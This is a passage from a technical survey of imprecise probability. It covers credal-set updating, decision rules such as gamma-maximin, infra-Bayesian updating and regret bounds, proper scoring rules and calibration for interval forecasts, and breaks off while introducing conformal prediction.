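The candidates can be priors, possible biases of a coin or trained models. After 7 successes in 10 trials, α = 0.15 keeps biases from 0.40 to 0.91, and α = 0.5 keeps those from 0.52 to 0.85. After 700 successes in 1,000 trials, α = 0.15 keeps biases from 0.67 to 0.73. Misrecorded results are no longer a serious obstacle, because a candidate that made the data 200 billion times less probable than the best candidate did falls below any reasonable threshold.

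The method can also represent a classifier's ignorance about a single scan. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) count the training examples near the new scan, weighted by similarity, and apply the threshold to those weighted counts. If nothing in the training data resembles the scan, the total is close to zero and almost every distribution meets the threshold. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) also uses a likelihood threshold, but applies it to whole models.

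One can object that α is as arbitrary as s or δ. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (Löhr, Mohr and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which ten tosses of a fair coin produce six heads. With α = 0.9, the credal set excludes the true probability of heads, 0.5. A low enough α would include it but widen the interval. The paper cites Denœux's derivation of relative likelihood from general principles, but that derivation justifies the ranking of the candidates, not the choice of α.

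A better reply is to choose α by how often the method may miss the truth. Under standard conditions and with plenty of data, Wilks' theorem gives the distribution of the true candidate's relative likelihood. For one unknown number, α = 0.15 keeps the truth about 95% of the time. The same coverage with ten unknown numbers requires α to be about 0.0001, so a threshold has no fixed meaning across models. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, removes the need for large samples by replacing relative likelihood with a calibrated score:

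$$\pi_z(\theta) = P_\theta\{R(Z,\theta) \le R(z,\theta)\}$$

Here z is the observed data, Z is data that θ might have produced, and R is the relative likelihood. The score is the probability that data from θ would fit θ no better than the observed data do. For a fair coin and seven heads in ten tosses, it is the probability of at least seven heads or at least seven tails, which is 0.34. The set of all θ with a score of at least 0.05 contains the true value in at least 95% of repeated experiments. Someone still has to decide how much error is tolerable by choosing 95% over 99%, but people can discuss that without knowing anything about the coin. The reply is weaker for neural networks, because engineers can't search all possible weights and the conditions for Wilks' theorem may not hold.

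The method also gives up some coherence over time, as *Learning by Ignoring the Most Wrong* acknowledges for a similar modified rule. In the three prisoners example, if the guard says "Brian", setting α = 0.9 discards every value of δ below 0.8, which puts Adam's chance of parole between 0.44 and 0.5. The same range results if the guard says "Carl", so Adam's chance rises from 1/3 either way, which makes a sure loss possible again. Setting α to 0.75 or lower prevents this in this example. Cheng (2019), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, gives axioms for a related family of rules with an adjustable willingness to discard priors. The family ranges from the generalised Bayes rule to a rule that keeps only the priors that predicted the evidence best.

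One could give priors weights that change with the evidence instead of discarding them, an approach Vallinder considers promising. Hibshman and Weninger (2021), in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, go further by building credal sets over credal sets. They conjecture that the highest levels converge on a uniform distribution over the original set, and finite simulations support this. If they are right, the method learns by arriving at one privileged prior, which credal sets were meant to avoid.

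### How far Dempster's rule escapes

Dempster's rule can start from ignorance, because combining a vacuous mass function with new evidence returns the evidence unchanged. Betty's report alone therefore gave Shafer a belief of 0.9.

Repeated trials first have to be turned into masses. Dempster imagined that each toss has a hidden number, drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, and that the coin lands heads if the number is below its bias. After seven heads and three tails, the bias must lie between the seventh and eighth smallest of the ten hidden numbers. These ten divide the range into eleven gaps, and the next toss's number is equally likely to fall into any of them. In the first seven gaps it guarantees heads, in the last three it guarantees tails, and in the remaining one it settles nothing. The belief in heads is therefore 7/11 and the plausibility 8/11, the same interval as Walley's model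 gives with s = 1. Unlike Walley's model, this one is hardly affected by rare recording errors:

| Method, after 7 successes in 10 trials | Perfect records | 1% error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised Bayes rule, all priors | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Imprecise Dirichlet model, s = 2 | 0.58 to 0.75 | 0 to 1 |
| Relative likelihood of at least 0.15 | 0.40 to 0.91 | 0.39 to 0.92 |
| Dempster's hidden numbers | 0.64 to 0.73 | 0.64 to 0.73 |

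Dempster's calculation gets its narrow interval by assuming that the hidden numbers are still evenly drawn after the results are known. But if the coin's bias were close to 0, seven heads would mean that seven of the numbers had been unusually small. Martin reports that Dempster called a similar step in Fisher's work a "continue to regard" operation. The step amounts to assuming that the tosses give no information about the hidden numbers, and a person with a definite prior would usually disagree. If her prior were Beta(1, 99), for example, she would give heads a probability of 8/110, or about 0.07, far below Dempster's 0.64. His figure can measure the support for heads from the tosses, but it isn't a lower bound on the probabilities that people with different priors could reasonably hold.

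## Choosing actions with imprecise probabilities

A doctor with one probability for each diagnosis can choose the action with the highest expected value. With a credal set, each action has a range of expected values, and the ranges often overlap. Suppose she can either discharge a patient or refer him to a specialist. Discharging is worth 2 if the patch is benign, −5 if it is malignant and 0 if it is an artefact, while referring is worth 0 in every case. The scan classifier assigns its usual masses of 0.5 to benign, 0.3 to "malignant or artefact" and 0.2 to the whole list. Giving each mass to the worst member of its set yields the lowest expected value of discharging, and giving it to the best member yields the highest:

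$$\underline{E} = 0.5(2) + 0.3(-5) + 0.2(-5) = -1.5, \qquad \overline{E} = 0.5(2) + 0.3(0) + 0.2(2) = 1.4$$

Discharging is therefore better than referring under some distributions and worse under others.

### Four decision rules

- **Gamma-maximin:** choose the action whose lowest expected value is highest.
- **Maximality:** reject an action if some single alternative has a higher expected value under every distribution in the credal set.
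- **E-admissibility:** keep an action only if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set.
- **Interval dominance:** reject an action if its highest expected value is below the lowest expected value of some alternative.

Under gamma-maximin the doctor refers the patient, because 0 is more than −1.5. The other three rules permit either action. If she instead applies the pignistic transform, which splits each mass equally among the answers it covers, discharging is worth 0.05 and she discharges. That result depends on the list of answers. If someone divides "malignant" into two kinds of tumour, each still worth −5, the pignistic value falls to −0.4 and she refers, although the range from −1.5 to 1.4 stays the same.

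With only two actions, maximality and E-admissibility always agree. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) uses six bets on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7 to show how the rules can differ.

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Expected value | Rules that permit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
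| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Gamma-maximin, maximality, interval dominance |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Interval dominance |

Every E-admissible action is maximal, because if an action is best under some distribution, no alternative can beat it under all of them. Every maximal action survives interval dominance, because an alternative whose worst expected payoff exceeds the action's best would beat it under every distribution. A gamma-maximin choice is also maximal, but it need not be E-admissible. For example, bet 5 has the highest worst-case expected payoff, but at every probability of heads, either bet 2 or bet 3 has a higher expected payoff. Troffaes points out that choosing bet 2 with probability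 20% and bet 3 with probability 80% gives an expected payoff of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands, which is more than bet 5's 2.35.

More information can only shorten the list of actions that the three permissive rules allow. Gamma-maximin usually selects one action even under complete ignorance, which is convenient for a program that must act. If a program can hand the decision to a human, a list of defensible actions may be more useful.

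Gamma-maximin also fits a common pattern of human choice that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single probability distribution fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite. The lower probabilities are 1/3 for red, 0 for blue, 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow", so gamma-maximin gives both preferences. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest instead that people suspect whoever offers the bet of manipulating the odds.

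### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that no acceptable rule connects probability intervals to actions. Let H be the claim that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses 10 if H is true and gains 15 otherwise. Bet B gains 15 if H is true and loses 10 otherwise. Someone offers an agent bet A and then, immediately after she accepts or rejects it, bet B. She knows this in advance, cares only about money, and learns nothing about H in between.

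Suppose an agent is offered two bets on H. Bet A loses 10 if H is true and wins 15 if H is false, while bet B wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 if H is false. Accepting both gains 5 for certain. If she has a single probability p for H, bet A is worth 15 − 25p and bet B is worth 25p − 10. She wants A if p is below 0.6 and B if p is above 0.4, so she always takes at least one. If she instead has an interval for H of 0.1 to 0.8, A is worth between −5 and 12.5 and B between −7.5 and 10. Judging each bet separately, she may refuse both and forgo the sure 5. Elga considers this irrational.

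Elga rejects several responses to this problem. One is that the agent could bet according to the midpoint of her interval, 0.45. She would then value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45, and it is hard to see how evidence too thin for an exact probability could support an exact price. Another is that refusing bet A could narrow her interval to 0.6–0.8, so that she accepts bet B. This would imply that someone should become more confident of rain merely because she put on a raincoat.

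She might also leave her beliefs alone and plan to accept B whenever she refuses A. Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Accepting B has the same consequences for Sally whether she refused A earlier or was never offered it, so Elga thinks rationality can't require her to accept B in one case and not in the other.

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that a gamma-maximin agent who looks ahead never refuses both bets. With the interval from 0.1 to 0.8, she can predict that she will accept B if she has accepted A, because adding B guarantees 5, while refusing it leaves her with a lowest expected value of −5. She can also predict that she will refuse B if she has refused A, because B's lowest expected value is −7.5. Accepting A therefore leads to 5 and refusing it leads to 0, so she accepts both bets. Chandler proves this for any interval,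 provided that the agent trusts her future rationality and memory and knows that her opinion of H won't change. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that gamma-maximin escapes the argument.

Chandler shows that E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance can still permit an agent who looks ahead to refuse both bets. Elga reports that Levi accepted this consequence because he saw no obligation to use the same distribution for two separate choices. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) also maintains that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that trouble with decisions would not show that the beliefs are wrong. An argument like Elga's would also prove that any two goods can be compared, which seems too strong.

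The fault in the permissive rules is narrower than Elga suggests. If the agent chose among the four combinations of answers at the start, all of these rules would forbid refusing both bets, because accepting both is better by 5 under every distribution. The agent can miss this gain only by deciding on the bets one at a time. An engineer can prevent this by having a program choose a whole plan at the start, but the program may later have reason to abandon it.

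### Paying to avoid information

In the example of the two fair tosses with unknown dependence, the probability p of two heads can be anything from 0 to 1/2. An agent chooses between a ticket that pays 10 if the second toss lands heads and a sure payment of 4. The ticket's expected value is 5 whatever p is, so she prefers it.

Now suppose she sees the first toss before choosing. Whichever way it lands, her interval for heads on the second toss dilates to 0–1. The ticket's lowest value falls to 0, so under gamma-maximin she takes the 4. If she foresees this, she will pay up to 1 not to see the first toss. Elga credits Teddy Seidenfeld with first showing, in 2004, that gamma-maximin can have this effect.

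She also abandons her own plan. Before the first toss, the plan "take the ticket whatever happens" is worth 5 under every distribution. "Take the 4 whatever happens" is worth 4, and taking the ticket after only one of the two results could be worth as little as 2. Under gamma-maximin she therefore plans to take the ticket whatever happens, but once she has seen the toss she prefers the 4. E-admissibility would permit her either to keep to the plan or to drop it.

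One repair, due to the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, changes the credal set by requiring it to be rectangular. A rectangular set contains every combination of a distribution for the first result with a possible distribution for what follows each result. In the original set, if heads on the second toss has probability 0.9 after heads, it must have probability 0.1 after tails. Making the set rectangular removes this link and adds distributions in which heads on the second toss has probability 0.9 in both cases, or 0 in both cases. The ticket's lowest value is then 0 from the start, so the agent plans to take the 4 and does so. Her choices are consistent and she has no reason to avoid looking, but her model no longer includes the fact that the second toss is fair.

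Another repair is to choose the best plan and follow it, so that the agent keeps the ticket and its value of 5. Elga objects that someone who doesn't mind breaking plans needs a further reason to follow them, and compares the rule "don't break plans" to "don't break mirrors". This objection is weaker for a machine, because its designer may want whatever policy had the best guarantee at the start. Planning is still difficult in practice, because a plan must cover every sequence of observations, and thirty yes-or-no observations allow about a billion sequences.

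### The infra-Bayesian update

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, builds the value of the original plan into the updating rule. It is meant for agents that can't describe their environment completely, for instance because it contains other agents as complex as they are. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities may describe the robot's own movements fairly well, but describing the behaviour of the people around it requires a set of distributions.

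Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, set out the update for a finite case. Each member of the agent's set is a probability distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset b. It values a payoff function f at

$$a(f) = \lambda E_\mu[f] + b$$

and the agent uses the lowest value over the set. At the start, λ is 1 and b is 0. When she learns that event L has occurred, each member changes as follows:

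$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\mu((1-L)g)\big)$$

Here L equals 1 on outcomes where the event occurs and 0 elsewhere, and g gives the payoffs of her plan. The update keeps the probabilities of outcomes where L is 1, without rescaling them separately. It then adds to the offset the plan's probability-weighted payoffs on the branches that did not occur.

In the ticket example, suppose the first toss lands heads. The plan was to take the ticket after tails too, so the offset is the ticket's contribution from the tails branch. The calculation needs only the two extreme distributions:

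| | Tosses never match (p = 0) | Tosses always match (p = 1/2) | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight kept on two heads | 0 | 1/2 | |
| Weight kept on heads, then tails | 1/2 | 0 | |
| Offset from the tails branch | 5 | 0 | |
| Take the ticket | 0 + 5 = 5 | 5 + 0 = 5 | 5 |
| Take the sure 4 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 |

The agent keeps the ticket, as she planned. If the tosses never match, the ticket is now worthless. But it would have been sure to win after tails, and the offset includes that possible win. A final step rescales all values so that a constant payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a constant payoff of 1 is worth 1. Here it doubles the values to 10 and 4, which doesn't affect the choice.

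If the set has only one member, the offset adds the same amount to every action, so the agent chooses exactly as she would under Bayes' rule. The update is also linear, so it creates no new extreme points and a program can store a fixed number of them. But Elga's objection to plans also applies here, because the agent gives weight to payoffs she knows can no longer occur. The method is more attractive to someone who wants to preserve the initial guarantee than to someone who thinks only the remaining possibilities matter.

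Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent, for small problems. In one test, the agent repeatedly chose between two arms, one with a 30% chance of paying 1 and the other with a 70% chance. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm could also lose the agent 1,000. The agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and planned for the worse case. Its regret is how much less it earned than an agent that knew which world it was in would have earned.

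| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The Bayesian agent did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent when its prior was right, and did badly only when its prior was extremely wrong. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution made its median regret about a hundred times larger.

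### Regret bounds from 2024 to 2026

A cautious agent should still learn which actions have good guarantees. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studies an agent that repeatedly picks one of several arms, each with a fixed but unknown credal set of outcomes. In each round an adversary may choose any distribution from the chosen arm's set. If V* is the highest guaranteed expected reward of any arm, regret after T rounds is

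$$R_T = T\,V^{*} - E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in round t. Kosoy proved an upper bound for a class of problems that includes ordinary linear bandits, in which an arm's average reward is a linear function of its known features. The bound grows in proportion to √T, so a hundred times as many rounds cut the average shortfall per round to a tenth.

Appel and Kosoy reduced the bound's dependence on the dimension Z of the class of models from Z² to Z. They also studied multi-step tasks in which an adversary influences how one state leads to the next. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, their regret bound is about $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, compared with an earlier bound of $H^2\sqrt[3]{SAT^2}$. The new bound is better when there are many episodes, but their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

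In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) give a polynomial-time learner for a special case. Rewards are linear, arms and outcomes lie in balls, and unknown linear equations restrict the average outcome of each arm. The learner's regret over T rounds is about √T, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so they are unlikely to have efficient learners.

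A simpler version of the learner, with regret of about $T^{2/3}$, keeps a region of arm and outcome combinations that it treats as possible, and plays the arm with the best worst case inside that region. If the average outcome over a block of rounds falls outside the region, the learner enlarges it. It never has to discover outcomes that the adversary could produce but doesn't.

All these bounds compare the learner with a guaranteed reward, which is an easier standard than the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy defend this choice by citing a proof that, in some multi-step problems, regret against the best action must grow exponentially with the number of steps. A low-regret learner also benefits from a harmless environment if some model in its class describes that environment tightly enough to guarantee a higher reward, but low regret guarantees almost nothing if the only correct model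 is vacuous.

### Credal learning for risk-averse decisions

Gamma-maximin guards against ignorance of the probabilities, but it still averages over outcomes. A treatment known to kill one patient in a hundred may have a good expected value under every distribution. Löhr and colleagues (October 2026) therefore combine credal sets with conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst fraction τ of cases (the worst 5% if τ = 0.05).

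Their method turns each credal set $\mathcal{Q}$ into a single forecast p by solving

$$\min_{p}\; \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}}\; E_q\big[\max(\ell(p,Y) - v,\, 0)\big]$$

where Y is the true answer, ℓ is the loss and v is a threshold below which losses don't count. The program sets v on held-out data so that about a share τ of losses exceed it. The forecast deliberately differs from the most accurate one. Suppose two answers have known probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is the negative logarithm of the forecast probability, and v is 0.5. The best forecast is then about 0.61 and 0.39. Raising 0.61 any further gains nothing, because the loss on that answer is already down to the threshold, so the rest goes to the unlikely answer. If τ is 1, the method reduces to ordinary gamma-maximin.

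Löhr and colleagues trained an image classifier on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, and tested it on images with five levels of corruption. They measured the worst 1%, 5% and 20% of losses. At every level their method equalled or beat the alternatives, which included two risk-averse methods without credal sets. Its average loss was slightly worse on lightly corrupted images and better on heavily corrupted ones.

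In a simulated driving task, a short route crossed three hazardous cells and a longer route was safe. The short route had the better average reward but led to a crash in about 27% of drives. Each agent planned from fixed records with only k observations of each hazardous cell. An agent that maximised estimated average reward always took the short route. An agent that used conditional value-at-risk with point estimates also took it when k was small, because it estimated the risk as zero until the records included a crash. The credal agent never crashed at any k. With a relative-likelihood cutoff of 0.15, five observations without a crash are compatible with a crash probability of up to 32%.

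The two risk-averse agents had the same attitude to risk, so comparing them isolates the benefit of the credal set. But the safe route was always the right choice for a risk-averse driver, so an agent that avoided the short route without looking at the data would also have had a crash rate of 0%. A harder test would include a safe route with few observations, where the credal agent's caution would put it at a disadvantage.

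## What it means for an imprecise forecast to be calibrated

In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) calls precise forecasts calibrated on a group of cases if they add up to the number of events that occur. For example, if the forecast probabilities of malignancy for ten scans sum to 4, four of the scans should show malignant growths. The natural version for intervals requires the number of events to lie between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. A classifier that gives every scan an interval from 0 to 1 always meets this requirement, because ten such intervals allow any number of malignant scans from 0 to 10, but its forecasts are useless.

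Precise forecasts can also be calibrated without being informative, like those of the program that gives every patient the clinic's overall malignancy rate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) therefore calls calibration a minimal requirement. But that program would no longer be calibrated if the clinic's rate changed, whereas no outcome could refute a forecast of 0 to 1.

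Asking for betting prices doesn't solve the problem. In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues describe a bookmaker whose opponent already knows the answer. To be sure of not losing, she must buy tickets at 0 and sell them at 1, whatever she believes. De Finetti knew that asking for prices encourages this kind of strategic behaviour, and he also studied a method without an opponent, which penalises forecasts for inaccuracy.

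### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule sets a penalty for each combination of forecast and outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. A forecaster whose real probability is p expects an average penalty of

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Her report doesn't affect p(1 − p), so she minimizes her expected penalty by reporting q = p. If she believes 0.7, her expected penalty is 0.21 when she reports 0.7 and 0.25 when she exaggerates to 0.9. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a lower expected penalty than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher one.

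Simple ways of extending squared-error scoring to interval forecasts create bad incentives. Suppose the penalty is the squared distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the interval. The interval from 0 to 1 then receives no penalty whatever happens, so every forecaster has an incentive to report it. If the penalty uses the farther end instead, a forecaster who admits ignorance by reporting the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 always receives a penalty of 0.49, while one who reports the single number 0.5 always receives 0.25.

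Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no real-valued scoring rule is strictly proper for imprecise forecasts. The reason is easiest to see for a single event, under three assumptions:

- The penalty is one real number that depends only on the reported interval and the outcome.
- It changes continuously as the ends of the interval move.
- Whatever interval a forecaster believes, she strictly prefers reporting it to reporting any other.

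The assumptions contradict each other. If two intervals had the same penalty when a growth is malignant, one of them would have a penalty no higher than the other's when the growth is not malignant. Someone who believed the other interval would then have no reason to prefer reporting it over the first. Every interval therefore needs its own penalty for "malignant". But the two ends of an interval can vary independently, so the possible intervals fill a triangle, and no continuous function can assign a different number to every point in a triangle.

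*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) explains that, given the 2012 result, a scoring rule must either weaken the incentive for honesty or let more precise forecasts dominate some imprecise ones. The paper also proves that only a rule that gives all forecasts the same score can meet a stricter standard, under which an honest report must do at least as well as any other according to every distribution in the forecaster's set. The set of a forecaster who knows nothing contains every distribution, so her vacuous report must score at least as well as any other whatever happens. A forecaster with a single distribution must expect her precise report to score at least as well as the vacuous one. If that distribution leaves every outcome possible, both conditions can hold only if the two reports always score the same.

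### Training a network to report its ignorance

Engineers train ordinary classifiers by minimising a proper score over the training examples, and several groups have tried to train networks to output second-order distributions in the same way. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, show why this fails. The simplest such loss averages the Brier score over the network's second-order distribution Q. For a coin whose true probability of heads is θ*, the expected loss is

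$$\big(\mathrm{mean}(Q)-\theta^*\big)^2 + \mathrm{variance}(Q) + \theta^*(1-\theta^*)$$

Variance only adds to the loss, so the loss is lowest when the network puts all its probability on one value. After one head and one tail, it will assign probability 1 to the coin being fair.

The usual fix adds a penalty, with weight λ, for departing from a flat distribution. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman prove that if λ is too small, the network's output still shows full certainty at any sample size, and that if λ is too large, some uncertainty remains however much data arrives. They also simulated tosses of a fair coin and measured the entropy of the learned second-order distribution, which ranges from 0 for certainty to 9.97 for the flat distribution. With λ = 0.00001, the entropy was 0 after only ten tosses, while with λ = 10 it was still 4.87 after 100,000. The entropy after 10,000 tosses with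 λ = 10 was the same as after 100 tosses with λ = 0.1, so it reflects the engineer's choice of λ as much as the evidence.

In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) ask whether a better loss could work. They prove that a loss cannot be even weakly proper if it is almost continuous and, for each answer, ranks predictions only by the average probability they give that answer. The same holds if the loss sometimes reverses that ranking and meets a technical condition on the losses for other answers. They acknowledge that these two cases don't cover every possible loss.

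Strict propriety fails for a simpler reason. The chance of heads on one toss depends only on the mean of the second-order distribution. Someone who believes Beta(1,1) and someone who believes Beta(500,500) both expect heads half the time, so any given report has the same expected loss for both, and no loss can make each strictly prefer to report her own distribution. Pairs of tosses of the same coin would distinguish the two beliefs, but a training set typically has only one label for each scan. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning at this level needs a prior, which affects how much uncertainty the network reports.

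### Bringing in the decision maker

Schervish and colleagues keep the ordinary Brier score but ask the doctor for every forecast she considers acceptable. If she follows E-admissibility, the acceptable forecasts are exactly the probabilities in her set, because each is the best report under one of her distributions. Under maximality, she also accepts every number between those probabilities. Under gamma-maximin, she accepts only the number in her interval closest to 0.5. A doctor with the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 and a doctor with the interval from 0 to 1 would then both report 0.5, so their scores would not reflect the difference in what they know. Even under E-admissibility, the method relies on the doctor to name all her acceptable forecasts, since the score doesn't penalise her for leaving some out.

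Singh and colleagues instead pay the forecaster a share of what the decision maker gains by acting on the forecast. This payment is proper if the decision maker announces in advance how she will reduce a set to one choice, for instance by averaging or by planning for the worst case. It is not strictly proper for any sensible rule, because a different report can lead to the same action. They therefore choose the rule at random after the report. Suppose the decision maker will draw a random weight between 0 and 1, use it to average the ends of the reported interval, and apply the Brier score to the result. A doctor who believes a probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7 then expects to lose an extra 0.013 by reporting 0.5, and an extra 0.03 by reporting 0 to 1.

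These figures assume that the doctor uses the same random weight to average her own two probabilities when she judges what a report is worth to her. Singh and colleagues defend this assumption by saying that forecasters can't resolve their indecision without the decision maker's help. A doctor who judged every report by its worst case would not have the same incentive. The rules in *Evaluating imprecise forecasts* (Konek, 2023) don't involve a decision maker. They average two kinds of error, accepting bets that are not really desirable and failing to accept bets that are. Anyone using these rules must also choose how heavily to weight each error.

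### Calibration as fair insurance

In *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) study data that come from a known set of distributions, such as several clinics with different malignancy rates. The user chooses an action by applying gamma-maximin to the forecast, and the forecast's score is the expected loss of that action under the worst distribution in the data. Reporting the true set never scores worse than reporting anything else, but it isn't always strictly better, because for every loss function there is some set for which reporting a single distribution inside it scores equally well. Reporting the true set has an advantage when the forecaster doesn't know the user's loss function, because for any other forecast there is some loss function under which the true set scores strictly better.

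They define calibration separately, by imagining that the forecaster insures the user against the losses from following its advice. The premium is the highest expected loss according to the forecast Q. With ℓ as the loss from the recommended action and $\mathcal{P}$ as the true set, the forecast is calibrated if the insurer just breaks even in the worst case:

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} E_P\Big[\ell - \max_{q \in Q} E_q[\ell]\Big] = 0$$

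Suppose malignancy rates range from 20% to 40% across clinics. Sending a patient home carries a loss of 100 if the growth is malignant and 0 otherwise, and a biopsy carries a loss of 50 either way.

| Forecast for "malignant" | Recommended action | Premium | Worst average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Send home | 30 | 40 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Send home | 40 | 40 |
| 0 to 1 | Biopsy | 50 | 50 |

The precise forecast recommends the same action as the true interval, so it scores equally well, but its premium doesn't cover the losses at the worst clinic. The vacuous forecast breaks even here, though at a higher cost. If a biopsy cost 150, the vacuous forecast would also recommend sending the patient home, and its premium would be 100 for a loss that averages at most 40. It would then fail the test because it is too pessimistic.

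Fröhlich and Williamson prove that applying the generalised Bayes rule to the true set gives a forecast that is calibrated for every loss function, and that no calibrated forecast using the same information has a lower premium. Any forecast with a different convex hull fails for some loss function. Under this definition, the interval from 0 to 1 is not automatically calibrated.

A low score and calibration can also conflict in practice. Fröhlich and Williamson used survey data to predict whether people had jobs, treating the 50 US states as groups with different distributions. For one loss function, the best single-probability model had an average test loss of 0.105 in its worst state, against 0.127 for a forecast that combined 50 separate state models into a set. But the set almost never underestimated its own losses, while the single-probability models sometimes underestimated theirs by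 a lot. The theory's main limitation is that its sets describe real variation between groups, not the forecaster's own lack of knowledge, which is the uncertainty an uninformed classifier has. Fröhlich and Williamson say that adding this second kind of uncertainty is an open problem.

### Coverage, width and repeated labels

Researchers who build credal classifiers often use two simpler measures. As *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* defines them, the coverage of a predictor H is how often its set contains the true distribution p* for a case x, and its efficiency falls as its intervals for the K answers get wider:

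$$C(H) = E\big[\mathbf{1}\{p^*(\cdot \mid x) \in H(x)\}\big], \qquad E(H) = 1 - E\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\overline{p}_k(x) - \underline{p}_k(x)\big)\Big]$$

The vacuous predictor has a coverage of 1 and an efficiency of 0. A precise predictor has an efficiency of 1 and usually a coverage near 0, because it would have to match the true distribution exactly. Intervals of 0.4 to 0.7 for benign, 0.2 to 0.5 for malignant and 0 to 0.2 for artefact have an average width of 0.27, which gives an efficiency of 0.73. Reporting both numbers makes it clear when a predictor achieves coverage by being vacuous, but it doesn't determine how much extra width is acceptable for more coverage. A classifier also gets a lower efficiency when it gives a wide interval for a good reason, such as having no similar training examples.

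Nobody observes the true distribution for a real scan, so researchers usually replace it with the labels of several annotators. If seven radiologists out of ten say "malignant", the researchers take the true probability to be 0.7. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Caprio, Stutz and colleagues, 2024) assumes that these shares would approach the true distribution if there were unlimited faithful annotators. With ten, the standard error is about 0.14, so the labels can't reliably show whether an interval of width 0.1 contains the truth. The shares may also differ from the actual rate of malignancy. Radiologists might split evenly over a type of scan that biopsies nearly always show to be malignant, and a classifier whose intervals contained their shares would then mislead the patient.

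One label per scan is enough to test the weaker property that some member of the credal set is calibrated. The tester finds the member, or weighted average of members, whose forecasts best fit the labels. She then simulates many sets of labels from it and rejects the credal set if the real labels fit worse than nearly all the simulated ones. Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 scans an interval from 0.3 to 0.7, and 85 of the scans show malignant growths. The best constant forecast in the set is 0.7. If that were the true probability, 85 or more scans would show malignant growths less than once in a thousand times, so the test rejects the set. If 50 had shown malignant growths, the best constant forecast would have been 0.5, and the set would have passed.

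Passing this test doesn't show that the set contains the right probability for any particular patient. The forecast of 0.5 would still be calibrated overall if all 50 malignant growths belonged to patients over 60. If the tester may choose a different member of the set for each scan, she has to choose using separate data, since otherwise she could fit her choices to the labels. A vacuous set always contains a calibrated forecast, so this test too is informative only when considered together with the set's width.

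### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives up on probabilities for individual cases and guarantees only how often a set of answers contains the correct one. It works with any trained classifier. To miss the correct diagnosis at most 10% of the time, an engineer could proceed as follows:

1. Set aside 99 labelled scans that the classifier has not seen.
2. Record the probability that the classifier gives to the correct diagnosis for each of them. This is its conformity score.
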